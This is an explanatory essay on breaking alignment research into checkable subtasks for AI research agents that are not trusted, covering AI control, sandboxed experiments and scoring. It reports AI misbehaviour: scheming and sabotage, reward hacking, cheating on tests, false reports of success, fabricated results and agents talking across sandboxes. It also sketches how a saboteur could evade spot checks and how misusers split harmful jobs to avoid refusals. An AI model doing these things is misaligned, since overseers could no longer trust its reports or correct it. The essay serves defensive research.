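# Decomposing alignment research into independently checkable subtasks

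## What it means to split alignment research into checkable pieces

Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and on finding out whether they do. Much of it is experimental. For example, a researcher might train a model to stop asserting things it has reason to think false, then test whether it has stopped. Other parts are closer to philosophy, such as working out what would count as deception in a language model, or what a result on a small model implies about a much stronger one.

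AI models now do some of this research, mostly experiments, partly because there are too few human researchers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), write that they have far more promising directions than researchers, so time spent on well-specified problems is taken from the vaguer ones that most need human judgement. They therefore built an automated alignment researcher, an AI agent that proposes, runs and reports experiments with little human direction. Such agents also cost much less than people. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), estimate that theirs cost roughly $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers.

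The other reason is speed. *AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, September 2026) reported disclosures from leading labs that AI is increasingly building its own next version. If AI labour helps labs make stronger models faster while safety work still waits on "slow, scarce humans" (Carlsmith, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, 2025), the safety work will probably come too late. *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the same motive, that safety research has to keep pace.

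### Why the results are hard to trust

A lab that delegates research to a model has to decide whether to trust the results. One worry is that the model has hidden aims. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent "scheming" if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. A scheming model could sabotage an experiment. It could also, as Carlsmith points out, withhold good work that it is able to do, which would leave no error to find. Some people inside the labs expect this to get harder to catch. Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to 'Trick Us'* (2026) quotes one researcher telling Axios that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". That is one researcher's forecast, but present methods cannot rule out hidden aims in a capable model. The field calls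 a model "untrusted" if it is capable enough to be useful but nobody has shown that it is free of such aims.

A model with no hidden aims can still produce work that only looks right, partly because developers train models by rewarding output that human judges approve of. The errors that survive training therefore tend to be the ones those judges miss. Bowkis and colleagues add that a model's mistakes may not resemble a person's. Their example is an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, and a reviewer might not think to look for it.

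There is already a fair amount of evidence of plausible but unsound work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of research agents, cites an analysis that found untested claims in about half of the reasoning traces it covered, and human reviewers who found fabricated or unsupported claims in AI-written manuscripts that had passed automated review. Chen and colleagues looked for cheating in 1,601 research attempts by their agents and confirmed it in 39, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score from noise in the scoring. This is reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what it was meant to measure. The 2.4% covers only what their monitor caught, and they note that these agents were not trying hard to evade detection.

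Most sciences correct errors when researchers build on a wrong result and see it fail. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research cannot rely on this. Nobody can safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does, so researchers study indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models, and readings of a model's internal states. If they interpret this evidence too optimistically, they may discover the mistake only after a developer has released a dangerous model.

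### Checking pieces when the whole is too long to check

AI control is the part of safety work that plans for the bad case. It consists of safety measures that should hold even if the model is working against its overseers, and researchers test such measures by pitting them against models that play the saboteur. Applied to research, the control question is how much useful work people can get out of a model they do not trust. Coverage is a way of stating the answer. It is the share of research work whose outputs people can rely on without trusting the model that produced them. Suppose a project takes 100 hours of model work, and people can verify the products of 70 of those hours by means that do not depend on the model's good faith. Coverage is then 70%. (A high figure can mislead. If the conclusion hangs on something in the other 30 hours, a dishonest worker needs nothing else.)

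Checking a whole project is usually infeasible. Chen and colleagues' agents made 1,601 attempts, each consisting of a training program and a short paper. A reviewer who spent one hour on each attempt would need forty working weeks, and an hour is little time to review someone else's training code.

The proposal is to divide the project into subtasks short enough to check. Each subtask has a stated input, output and test for accepting the output. Separate instances of a model do the subtasks. An instance is one running copy of the model, with its own context and no memory shared with other copies unless someone supplies it. Experiments run in isolation, fresh instances repeat the important ones, and a trusted person or system combines the results.

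Splitting might help with both worries. An honest mistake is easier to spot in two pages than in two hundred. Hidden aims don't matter if the acceptance test is good enough, because the test applies only to the output. A correct proof, for example, is correct whoever wrote it. A worker that sees only its own piece may also be unable to tell which answer would serve its aims. Carlsmith considers trying to get good research even out of scheming AIs, but he finds the idea "quite scary" and thinks it would likely require strong methods for evaluating the research itself, rather than the AI that did it. Splitting is one attempt to supply those methods.

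### Factored cognition and iterated amplification

The idea of splitting up a task is older than AI systems that do research, and it began as an answer to a different problem. Training a model on a task requires some way to judge how well it did, and for some tasks nobody can judge that. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of comparing two designs for a city's transit system. One person's opinion may be far from the best answer, and data on how the system performs takes ten years to arrive.

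Their method, iterated amplification, builds the missing judgement out of smaller ones. Given a question, a human expert H asks a fixed number of subquestions, one at a time, and copies of a model X answer them. H then uses those answers to answer the original question. For the transit system, the subquestions might concern construction costs, likely delays, or which groups of passengers each design serves badly. The combination of H and the copies, written Amplify^H(X), should do somewhat better than X alone. X then learns to predict the combination's answers, which makes it a better helper when the process is repeated. If all goes well, X ends up approximating what an exponentially large team of copies of H would have concluded.

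Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems. In one, the model saw a rule that shuffles 64 items and had to determine where a given item lands after many shuffles. To find where an item lands after 20 shuffles, one helper can work out where it lands after 10, and a second can work out where an item starting from that position lands after 10 more. Neither helper needs to know that the original question was about 20. Trained this way, the model learned all five problems almost as fast as a model that received the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting procedure per problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of worked examples. But a hand-written algorithm stood in for the human, H, throughout, and the problems all had a known rule for splitting. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments don't show whether people can split interesting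 real-world tasks.

Ought (2018), a San Francisco non-profit that had started working on the question a few months earlier, asked whether people could answer difficult questions by dividing the thinking among workers "who don't know the big picture". It called this factored cognition, which means solving a hard problem by splitting it into self-contained parts, each done by a worker who sees little or nothing of the rest. Ought published a review of the background in March 2018. By July it had two software prototypes for building trees of questions and answers, but had run only informal single-user trials. It later ran experiments with groups of people, including a programming relay and a test of checking arguments one step at a time.

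Ought's *Factored Cognition* explains the idea with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes to answer a question, and you can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, each of whom also has 15 minutes. If every copy can delegate to 100 copies of its own, two levels of delegation supply 10,100 assistants. The point is to consider which problems such a group could solve and which it couldn't solve at any size.

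The assistants in this story are "just as capable and motivated as you are". Christiano and colleagues make a similar assumption. One reason they give why copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than people is that the copies are "trained exclusively to solve the problem they are given", so the organiser doesn't have to deal with incentives, politics or conflicting preferences. The early work therefore studied whether limited but honest workers can solve hard problems together. Splitting up alignment research raises the same question, along with the harder one of whether workers who may be dishonest can still be useful.

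The addition changes what a good split has to do. Iterated amplification only needs the team to do better than a single copy, and Christiano and colleagues reckon that even a 10% improvement gives X something to learn from. That standard is adequate when errors fall more or less at random. But a saboteur can give nine sound answers and deliberately spoil the one the conclusion depends on. Average quality is then a poor guide, so each piece needs its own test.

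### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Whether a piece can have such a test depends on the kind of task. Bowkis and colleagues, building on work by the alignment researcher Jan Leike, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear success criteria on which experts reliably agree. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, but this alone does not make them difficult to check. Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus is fuzzy because hardly anyone could write down the rule they use, yet people can tell at a glance whether an answer is right.

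The problem is fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, meaning that human judgement of the output is systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues' leading example is deciding what the result of a stand-in experiment implies about the alignment of the model people actually care about. If reviewers' errors were independent, a lab could reduce them by hiring more reviewers and taking the majority view. But when reviewers tend to err in the same direction, adding more of them mostly increases confidence in the answer, not its accuracy.

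Carlsmith similarly sorts research by how people evaluate it. They judge some work only by whether it makes a number go up. In ordinary science, they judge whether a hypothesis fits the data, and humanity has a decent record of doing this. People have few ways to evaluate conceptual work except by thinking about it, and their record there is much weaker. Carlsmith is therefore more hopeful about automating the empirical part of alignment research.

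A short subtask is not necessarily easy to check. "Is this experiment relevant?" is a short question, but answers to it can be as hard to supervise as the project it came from. Bowkis and colleagues raise this as an objection to splitting in general, because some subtasks will still require judgements on which experts disagree. They think splitting remains useful as long as people can judge each subtask more reliably than the whole, but they consider it an open question how far this holds for alignment research.

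### A running example

The sections that follow keep returning to one project. Its question is: *does training method M make model X less deceptive without making it less capable?* The pieces are these:

- Survey known methods, to learn what others have tried against deception and how it went.
- Train the model: apply M to X, and keep an untouched copy of X for comparison.
- Score it on hidden tests. These are held-out tests, which the researcher never sees, and they show whether an improvement extends beyond the scores it was tuned on.
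- Repeat the run with a separate instance that works from the same instructions.
- Check the write-up against the code, in case the experiment described is not the experiment that ran.
- Judge whether the tests measure the deception that matters.
- Combine the results into an answer, which may in turn feed an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely a model is to be safe to deploy.

The study by Chen and colleagues is the closest real case, and it shows how much of a question like this must be defined before work begins. Deception was one of ten faults they had agents try to train away. X was Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. "Deceptive" meant that the model, when pressured, stated something it privately knew to be false. "Less capable" meant a clear drop on any of three public tests, which covered college-level knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. A method failed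 if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any test lay entirely below the original's. Chen and colleagues concede that a method could pass all three tests and still damage an ability they did not measure.

Their set-up made several of the pieces separate jobs. Four agents surveyed the literature, a separate evaluator did the scoring and kept the held-out data from the researchers, and a monitor compared each write-up with its code. The split was only partial, because a single agent still chose the method, wrote it up and trained the model, and the agents could read one another's results. People had already chosen the tests, and so defined "deceptive", before the first agent started work.

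## Deciding what to split and writing each piece

Splitting a project into short tasks doesn't help if nobody can tell whether each task was done well. So before splitting the work, someone has to identify which parts could have a real acceptance test.

### What a task needs before it can be a piece

Someone other than the worker must be able to check the output without trusting the worker. A checker might score it, run it again, prove it (ideally in a form that a computer can verify), or compare it with a known answer. "Train the model and hand over the weights" meets this condition because an evaluator can load the weights and test them. "Explain why the training worked" doesn't, though it might if the worker also had to use the explanation to predict the result of an experiment that nobody has run yet.

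Checking also has to take less effort than doing the work, and the people who set the task partly control how much less. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* discusses making checks easier by preparing for them, as the programming-exercise site LeetCode does with ready-made test cases. Preparation may not cover every answer. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones helps, but someone still has to look up any other name. In research, checking can take much less time than doing the work. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying their agents' solutions than they think they would have needed to propose them, though they expect ideas that are harder to verify if developers reward only outcomes.

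A task that is expensive to check is different from one that nobody knows how to check. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares the usual division into easy and hard to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens, and a reader commented that AI will probably automate the merely expensive tasks sooner. Repeating a week-long training run costs a lot, but it gives the lab a definite answer. More money would not settle whether a new definition of deception is the right one.

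Finally, whoever checks the output has to be able to tell when it is wrong. A task can have a precise score and still fail this condition. For example, on two of their three datasets, Wen and colleagues' agents found ways to score well without using the supervision that the experiment was supposed to study. The condition is harder to meet when the worker may be dishonest. Carlsmith compares this to reviewing an employee's code, where a review that catches every innocent bug may still miss the ones the employee is trying to hide. He adds that physics and biology have a good record of evaluating research, but they built it without facing much deliberate sabotage.

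One way to find out whether an acceptance test is strict enough is to plant errors and see if the checker finds them. Carlsmith suggests something like this for philosophy. Researchers could write subtly bad arguments and measure whether AI help makes people better at detecting them. Bowkis and colleagues propose a version for whole bodies of research. One team prompts an agent to hide errors in a set of papers, and another team tries to catch them.

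### Empirical and conceptual research

Carlsmith's division between empirical and conceptual research is useful for this sorting because it depends on how work can be checked, not on what kind of thinking produced it. Relativity was a conceptual advance, but physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics, so by his definition it isn't conceptual research. His empirical examples include measuring whether a weak model's supervision can bring out a stronger model's abilities, and testing whether auditors can find a hidden objective deliberately trained into a model. His conceptual examples include attempts to define agency formally, the early case for worrying about misaligned AI, and iterated amplification when it was new.

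A topic can move between conceptual and empirical. Claims about deceptive models used to be purely theoretical, but researchers can now test some of them on stronger models. Carlsmith counts work as conceptual if the evidence won't be available before someone has to rely on the work. So a question that is empirical for a lab with two years to answer it could be conceptual for a lab that has to decide on a release next month.

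He is more hopeful about empirical work even when the workers might be scheming, because the methods for judging its output are stronger. This is also the reason to split the empirical work first.

### Six alignment tasks, sorted

| Task | Is there a definite check? | Is checking cheaper than doing? | Would a wrong output look wrong? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training with a weaker model's labels | Yes, against true labels that the worker never sees | Yes | Usually, unless the data contain shortcuts |
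| Reducing a measured failure | Yes, with hidden tests | Yes | Yes, as far as the tests measure the right thing |
| Red teaming | For an attack that works | For an attack that works | Not if the report is "found nothing" |
| Interpretability | Partly, by changing the model's internals | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Eliciting what a model knows | Only where people know the answer already | Only there | Not in the cases that matter |
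| Threat modelling | Rarely in time | Rarely | Often not |

In the first task, a strong model learns from labels that a weaker model produced, which stands in for people supervising an AI smarter than they are. Wen and colleagues call it "outcome-gradable" and score it by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

Here w is the weak model's accuracy, c is the strong model's accuracy when trained on true labels, and s is its accuracy with the method under test. If w is 60%, c is 80% and s is 75%, the method has recovered 0.75 of the gap. The check works because true labels exist and the experimenters can hide them. The experiment stands in for a situation where nobody has the true labels, so although the score is definite, its relevance to that situation is a matter of judgement.

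Chen and colleagues gave their agents the task of reducing a measured failure. They chose it partly because benchmarks written beforehand, rather than people's open-ended judgement, decide whether a fix works. They contrast it with eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows even where no person can check the report. A researcher can score an elicitation method on questions with known answers, but the method is only needed for questions whose answers aren't known. A model that reports what people would believe would get the same score on the known questions as one that reports what it knows.

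Red teaming means trying to make a model misbehave. A transcript in which the model does something harmful is easy to check, and it doesn't matter who found it. A report of no problems is much weaker evidence, since a lazy or dishonest red-teamer would write the same report. A lab could split the search for attacks among untrusted workers and keep whatever they find, but it shouldn't treat their failure to find any as a sign that the model is safe.

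Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, falls in between. Carlsmith cites work that traced how a model reasons backwards from a false answer it has already settled on. The researchers then altered the internal features they believed were responsible, to see whether the behaviour changed as they had predicted. Other people can repeat that intervention. It is harder to check whether the researchers' explanation covers everything important about the behaviour, and safety arguments often depend on that.

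Threat modelling, working out how an AI system might come to cause harm, is mostly conceptual in Carlsmith's sense. Some of it can be split into checkable questions, such as whether a current model ever takes a particular step in a harm scenario, but the judgement that the scenario covers the main dangers can't be split this way.

### Judgement calls inside tasks that look crisp

The sorting so far treats each task as a single unit, which makes some tasks look more clear-cut than they are. Bowkis and colleagues use automated red teaming as their example. An agent given this seemingly well-defined task still has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the environment, how to interpret what the model did, and how to present the results. Each choice may be reasonable, but it affects how people later judge whether the experiment was valid and how far it overlaps with other evidence.

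The word "deceptive" causes the same problem in the running example. Chen and colleagues distinguish a model that lies under pressure from one that follows an instruction to lie, and warn that a fix for one may have no effect on the other. They tested only the first, so their score, though clear-cut, gives little information about the second.

A lab can make some of these decisions itself, once, before any agent starts. Chen and colleagues read roughly 25 examples and 25 model answers by hand for every benchmark they considered. They checked that the labels were correct, that the benchmark differed from others testing the same failure, and that it brought out the intended behaviour rather than a misunderstanding of the question. They also required the untrained model to score between 0.05 and 0.9, because a higher score left too little room to improve and a lower one might mean the model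 lacked the ability that the test assumed.

Other decisions are too small and too many to make in advance. An agent that writes an experiment's code also decides how to treat a crashed run, what to plot, and which odd patterns to mention. Bowkis and colleagues suggest requiring agents to point reviewers to their important decision points. That should help with honest mistakes but does less against a saboteur, who would leave the relevant decision off the list. Any choice that could change the answer is therefore better settled in the written piece.

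### Writing the instructions

The briefing Chen and colleagues give their agents is a reasonable template for the context to supply. It defines the failure as a specific behaviour, explains the scoring, lists each benchmark with the model's current score, mentions that a hidden test exists, and sets out the rules. For hallucination, the definition requires the model to assert only what the source document supports while remaining useful. Chen and colleagues name the benchmarks because a human researcher would know them too, but the agents never see the questions.

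A worker can also learn things from the context that nobody meant to reveal. A file name can show what a test is for, and Bowkis and colleagues note that models can recognise authorship from clues too subtle for a human reviewer to look for. Checking the instructions for leaks is therefore necessary but probably not sufficient.

Wen and colleagues found that agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence, from proposing an idea through planning, coding and a quick trial to full training, than when they had no prescribed workflow. When an idea rested on a doubtful assumption, the agents without a workflow tested the assumption first with a small experiment, while the others had to go on to the full one. Agents also did much worse when given detailed ideas generated in advance than when given loose directions. Wen and colleagues made these observations during development and did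 not validate them at full scale, but the results are a reason to be cautious about splitting research finely. A piece should fix whatever the research question depends on, along with the form of the output, and leave the rest to the worker.

How hard an output is to check depends largely on its form. Chen and colleagues' agents submit a trained model rather than a list of answers, so they have no answers to fit to the test. Before training, each agent also writes a short paper with its method, data and settings but no results, and the system freezes the text so that the agent can't adjust its reasons to suit the score. One of the human researchers in the same study went further and listed every prompt template word for word, so that a monitor could check the data mechanically. For a literature survey, the equivalent is to ask, as Chen and colleagues did, for a recipe that someone could follow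 rather than just a citation.

People should fix the acceptance test before they see any output, because otherwise they may lower the bar for a result they like. They should also work out what the test would miss. For example, Chen and colleagues' capability check uses 200 questions. At a score near 50%, a 95% confidence interval extends about 7 points to each side, so two models' intervals separate only when their scores differ by about 14 points. Chen and colleagues put the threshold in their own data at roughly 11 to 13 points. Their best method against deception lost between 9.5 and 12 points on following instructions and still passed. They say the check rules out a collapse in capability but doesn't certify that capability is unchanged. This matters a lot for the running example, since half of the question is whether X becomes less capable. Catching a 3-point drop by the same rule would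 take about 4,300 questions, or fewer if the analysis compares the two models question by question.

Pieces should be small, and each should include an acceptable way to report failure. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that stop early, claim to have finished, and play down problems, mostly on larger and harder tasks. This is one person's experience, but Bowkis and colleagues cite supporting figures from developers. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Both models are from the first half of 2026.

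Subtasks can also be too small. "Choose a learning rate" is a short task, but nobody can tell whether the choice was good without running the training, so the two belong in the same subtask. It is sensible to stop splitting when the next split would leave a part that can't be checked on its own.

### One piece in full

Here is the training piece of the running example. X is Gemma-2-2B, and M trains the model to answer under pressure the same way it answers without pressure. M simplifies an idea that a human researcher submitted to Chen and colleagues' study. The thresholds are illustrative.

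| Part | Text of the piece |
| --- | --- |
| Context | Model X often states a fact correctly when a user asks plainly, then contradicts it when the user applies pressure. Train X to give the same answer in both cases. A separate evaluator will score the trained model on tests you will not see. |
| Input | The weights of X. 1,000 short science questions with reference answers. 35 pressure templates, such as a claim that everyone else disagrees. One GPU for two hours. |
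| Fixed steps | Ask X each question five times in neutral wording. Keep the questions where at least four answers match the reference. Add pressure templates to those questions. As the target, use X's own answer to the plain question, which X gives under a short instruction to be honest. Leave that instruction out of the training data. |
| Your choice | Learning rate, number of passes, order of work, and any small trials you want to run first. Record each choice and your reason. |
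| Output | The trained weights. Code that rebuilds them with one command. A data file that gives the question, template, random seed and target for every row. One page on the method, which you write before training and which contains no results. |
| Rules | Use no text from any other model and no benchmark data. If you cannot finish, say where you stopped and hand over what you have. The checker will record this as an incomplete run and not as a fault. |
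| Acceptance test | (a) The code runs from a clean start, and the rebuilt model gives the same answer as the submitted one on at least 190 of 200 new prompts. (b) A script matches every row to a supplied question and template, and regenerates its target from X. (c) A person reads 50 random rows and finds at most one target that fails to state the correct fact. (d) On 100 similar rows that the worker never received, the trained model's prediction error is at least a fifth lower than X's. |

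The acceptance test deliberately omits the deception score, and condition (d) checks only whether the training took hold. The project is meant to find out whether M works, so the checker has to accept a run in which M was applied properly and did nothing. If it accepted only runs in which deception fell, the project could never produce a negative answer, and the worker would have a reason to exaggerate the drop.

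The conditions also differ in strength. The script in (b) covers every row, which leaves little room to tamper with the data, but reading 50 rows is a weaker check. Data with one bad row in ten would pass about 3% of the time, and data with one in a hundred would pass about 91% of the time. A worker trying to make M look useless could still choose a poor learning rate that barely satisfies (d), which is one reason to have a separate instance repeat the run.

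### Who does the splitting

Whoever chooses the pieces also decides what evidence there will be. If the splitter in the running example leaves out "judge whether the tests measure the deception that matters", every remaining piece can pass and the answer can still be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues list steering a body of research, which includes judging whether it is broad enough, among the fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, and choosing the pieces is a small version of that task.

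In iterated amplification, a person split the task. In the early stage of automation that Bowkis and colleagues sketch, people still set the targets and the overall direction. Later, agents propose their own metrics, and a flaw in a metric spreads to all the research that optimises against it. Wen and colleagues also expect the bottleneck to move from having and testing ideas to designing the evaluations. If that's right, writing acceptance tests should be among the last tasks a lab delegates.

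People may not be able to split everything by hand, however. *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks*, a 2025 position paper, proposes training an AI to do it. The AI would be rewarded for producing subtasks in a set format, keeping each one within a weaker model's ability, and getting the right final answer when the parts are put back together. The paper leaves open whether the whole is sound whenever its parts are. Alignment research adds another difficulty, because rewarding correct final answers requires knowing them. The training would therefore have to use problems that people can already solve, in the hope that the skill carries over.

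Sandoval, in *Task Decomposition for AI Control*, proposes that someone check an untrusted model's split of a project as well as its answers. Reading a list of seven pieces takes minutes, but noticing that an eighth is missing is harder, so it might help to have a person and a model split the project separately and compare their lists.

### Hiding the larger aim

A splitter can also choose pieces so that the workers don't know what the pieces are for. A contributor to an online alignment forum proposed this in 2025. People who misuse AI already break a harmful job into innocent-looking parts so that the model won't refuse. A lab could do the same with a model that may be misaligned, giving it parts of alignment work that it can't recognise as such and so has no particular reason to sabotage. The contributor's example was a program that screens AI outputs for manipulation before any person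 reads them. Much of its code is ordinary, and a model could write those parts without learning what the whole program does.

Such a model could still spoil pieces at random, so the proposal adds careful checks on some of them. Suppose there are 100 pieces, one of them is critical, and each has an independent 10% chance of getting a check that would expose any sabotage. A saboteur that knows which piece is critical spoils only that one and goes undetected 90% of the time. One that doesn't know has to spoil 50 pieces for a 50% chance of hitting the critical one, and the probability that all 50 go undetected is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

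Other contributors objected that hard problems are difficult to split this way, and that even an honest model's output may still be impossible to verify. Another objection was that the proposal needs an odd combination of abilities, since the model must be clever enough to fool its overseers but unable to recognise a crucial step in an alignment project. The hardest parts of alignment are probably also the easiest to recognise.

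The author largely accepted this, replying that the proposal is one tool among several, meant only to prevent sabotage by scheming models, and of no use for the parts of alignment research that can't be split or disguised. It is unclear how much work the proposal covers within those limits. Carlsmith raises the related question of how much an AI doing interpretability or oversight research needs to know about the wider situation.

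Disguising a piece also conflicts with giving the worker good instructions. In the running example, a lab could easily hide the purpose of the script that matches rows to templates. The training piece is harder to disguise because its context openly describes a model that contradicts itself under pressure. Removing that description would make the piece harder to recognise, but the worker would have less information for choosing the settings that the piece doesn't specify.

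## Running experiments in isolation and scoring the results

A worker needs a place to run each subtask, and something other than the worker has to score the result. Wen et al. and Chen et al. both built systems that do this for alignment experiments. The systems are similar, but they differ in what the agent submits for scoring, which affects how it can cheat.

### One attempt, from sandbox to score

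In both systems an agent works in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment with its own files and tools. The sandbox is mainly meant to keep the agent from seeing the answers. Wen and colleagues removed all training and test labels from the sandboxes, so an agent had to send its predictions to a remote server to get a score. They also kept the important logs outside, where an agent couldn't delete them by accident.

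The agents posted findings to a forum and could download each other's code, so if two of them report that the same trick works, one may have read it from the other. Even when a lab intends to isolate agents, the isolation can fail. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the independent evaluator METR found that OpenAI agents in supposedly separate sandboxes had been communicating.

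Chen and colleagues used operating-system permissions to protect their held-out data. Only the evaluator's user account can read the data, and the agents' programs run under a different account. An agent leaves its trained model in an agreed place and gets back aggregate scores, never individual test questions.

Every method in their study trained on one H200 GPU (a data-centre chip) for roughly 30 minutes, so none could score higher just by training for longer. Each agent stopped after 48 hours or once its scores levelled off. The agents rarely proposed reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards on its own trial answers, and Chen and colleagues attribute this to the short training time. A method that fails under these conditions may only have needed more training time.

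Suppose an agent in this system is working on the running example and wants to try method M on model X. One attempt goes like this:

1. The agent writes its results-free description of M, which the system freezes and later posts next to the score.
2. A monitor reads the code. It rejects the method if the code uses benchmark data, or if any training text comes from a larger model or from the agent itself.
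3. Another monitor compares the code with the description. It rejects the method if the two differ materially, or if the description omits something a reader would need to repeat the run.
4. The agent trains X within the budget. Approval covers only that exact code, so an edit sends the method back to the monitors.
5. The evaluator loads the trained weights, runs the tests and returns the scores. It refuses to score a method that the monitors have not approved.

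The comparison in step 3 is necessary because agents' write-ups are unreliable. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested three leading agents across 13 areas of computer science and found that they routinely fail to plan, carry out and faithfully report experiments, and that they fabricated some results. A reviewer who sees only an agent's write-up cannot tell whether the code did something different.

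Freezing the description does nothing about a team that tries 150 methods, describes each one honestly, and reports the luckiest.

The monitors have limits too. The one that reads the code is Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that writes it, so the two may overlook the same things, and a scheming model might approve the work of its own copies. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a test for locating reward hacks and found that current research agents can't yet do it well enough. Automated checking should still catch a lot of careless rule-breaking, and it uses little enough compute to run on every method. But a lab should have a person read the code of any method it intends to use.

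### Nine agents on weak-to-strong supervision

Wen and colleagues gave nine agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's labels. Both models were from the Qwen family, the weak one with 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one with 4 billion. On the main dataset, the task was to judge which of two chat replies is better.

The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR), where 0 means that the strong student model only matches its weak teacher and 1 means that it does as well as it would if trained on true labels. The score is negative if the student does worse than its teacher.

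Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents then reached 0.97 in five days. This took 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 in computing and model fees, or $22 per agent-hour.

This is a very large improvement, but it doesn't compare people and agents under the same conditions. The two people tuned existing methods instead of looking for new ones, and if they worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours in total. The 0.97 is also probably somewhat too high. Agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. As Wen and colleagues point out, this in effect turned the test set into a validation set, which is data researchers use to choose between methods. The chosen method's score on such data tends to overstate how good it is.

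The methods were mostly understandable. One, which scored 0.75, uses the strong model's internal representations to check whether similar training examples have the same weak label. It then trains only on the half of the data whose labels best fit this pattern. This makes sense because a label that differs from those of similar examples is more likely to be one of the weak teacher's mistakes.

The results are more informative on data that the agents had not been optimising for. Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods to judging whether solutions to mathematics and coding problems are correct. They let themselves adjust the settings but not the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The code score is about half the method's score on chat but still double the best human-tuned result. The other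 method scored 0.75 on mathematics and reduced performance on code. Wen and colleagues explain that it relies heavily on the strong model's own untrained guesses, which are much weaker on code.

They also tried a method in production, using Anthropic's training infrastructure to teach Claude Sonnet 4 which chat replies are more helpful. The best configuration improved the held-out score by half a point, which is within the noise.

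Accounts of this trial differ on which method it tested. Anthropic's announcement describes it as the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* calls it the winning one. But Wen and colleagues, in their technical account, identify it as a method that had scored 0.78. This method uses the strong model's preferences to estimate how likely each weak label is to be wrong, then corrects the labels. On the production data, those preferences were too weak for the method to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they measured the preferences badly, because they asked the model only for a one-letter choice without letting it reason first.

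So the trial doesn't show that the 0.97 method fails in production. It is one attempt with one method, which makes it weak evidence about automated research in general. But it fits a pattern Wen and colleagues noticed across the project, where the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they worked on. A lab that wants to use such a method on a new model has to test it again on that model.

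### Ten failures and a geometric mean

Chen and colleagues' agents worked in teams of five on ten alignment failures, one at a time. The failures were deception, reward hacking, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), power seeking, hallucination, social bias, complying with jailbreaks, obeying instructions hidden in data, violating privacy, and concealing uncertainty. The target models were open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

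Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and on each one the evaluator computed the fraction of the safety gap that a method closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the untrained model's score, and 1 is a perfect score. If X starts at 0.4 and reaches 0.7 after training, the method has closed half the gap. This measure is much like PGR, but with a perfect score as the ceiling.

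The evaluator combined these fractions into one score per method by taking their geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n fractions), so an agent can't score well by improving the easy benchmarks and ignoring a hard one. For deception, the benchmarks tested whether the model denies facts it knows, whether it continues a false passage, and whether it writes disinformation. Suppose M closes 90% of the gap on the first two and none of it on disinformation. The ordinary average would be (0.9 + 0.9 + 0) / 3 = 0.6, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0, which is 0. Closing 1% of the gap on disinformation would raise the geometric mean only to about 0.2. A method that closes 60% of the gap on all three benchmarks gets 0.6 on both measures.

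Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) show in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* how an average score can hide a regional loss. They had an agent improve a model that predicts how much land burns in wildfires. Two of its candidates had nearly identical global scores, 0.6774 and 0.6767, but the higher-scoring one had lost 0.086 on boreal forest, where large fires do happen, while the other had lost only 0.004. Improvements elsewhere had offset the loss in the global score. They conclude that a separate process should examine the results by region and make the decision, because the agent has been optimising the misleading global score. Their clearest evidence is a single run, but any average over unlike parts can hide losses in the same way.

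Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when agents see only one benchmark. A team working on hidden instructions closed 71% of the gap on the benchmark it was scored on, but the same method closed 2% and −12% on two related benchmarks the team hadn't seen. In a larger version with three teams working on jailbreaks, each team improved its score on its own benchmark, but the average change on the unseen ones was close to zero. These results strongly support using several benchmarks in the running example, because a model that scores as "less deceptive" on one test may only have learned that test.

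The geometric mean works less well when some scores have little room to improve. In a later experiment, Chen and colleagues scored ten kinds of harm at once. The untrained models were already fairly safe on most of them, so a single unchanged score could have reduced the mean to zero despite progress on the others. They took the geometric mean of only the scores that improved and multiplied it by the share that improved. A method that closes 40% of the gap on each of only five of the ten gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

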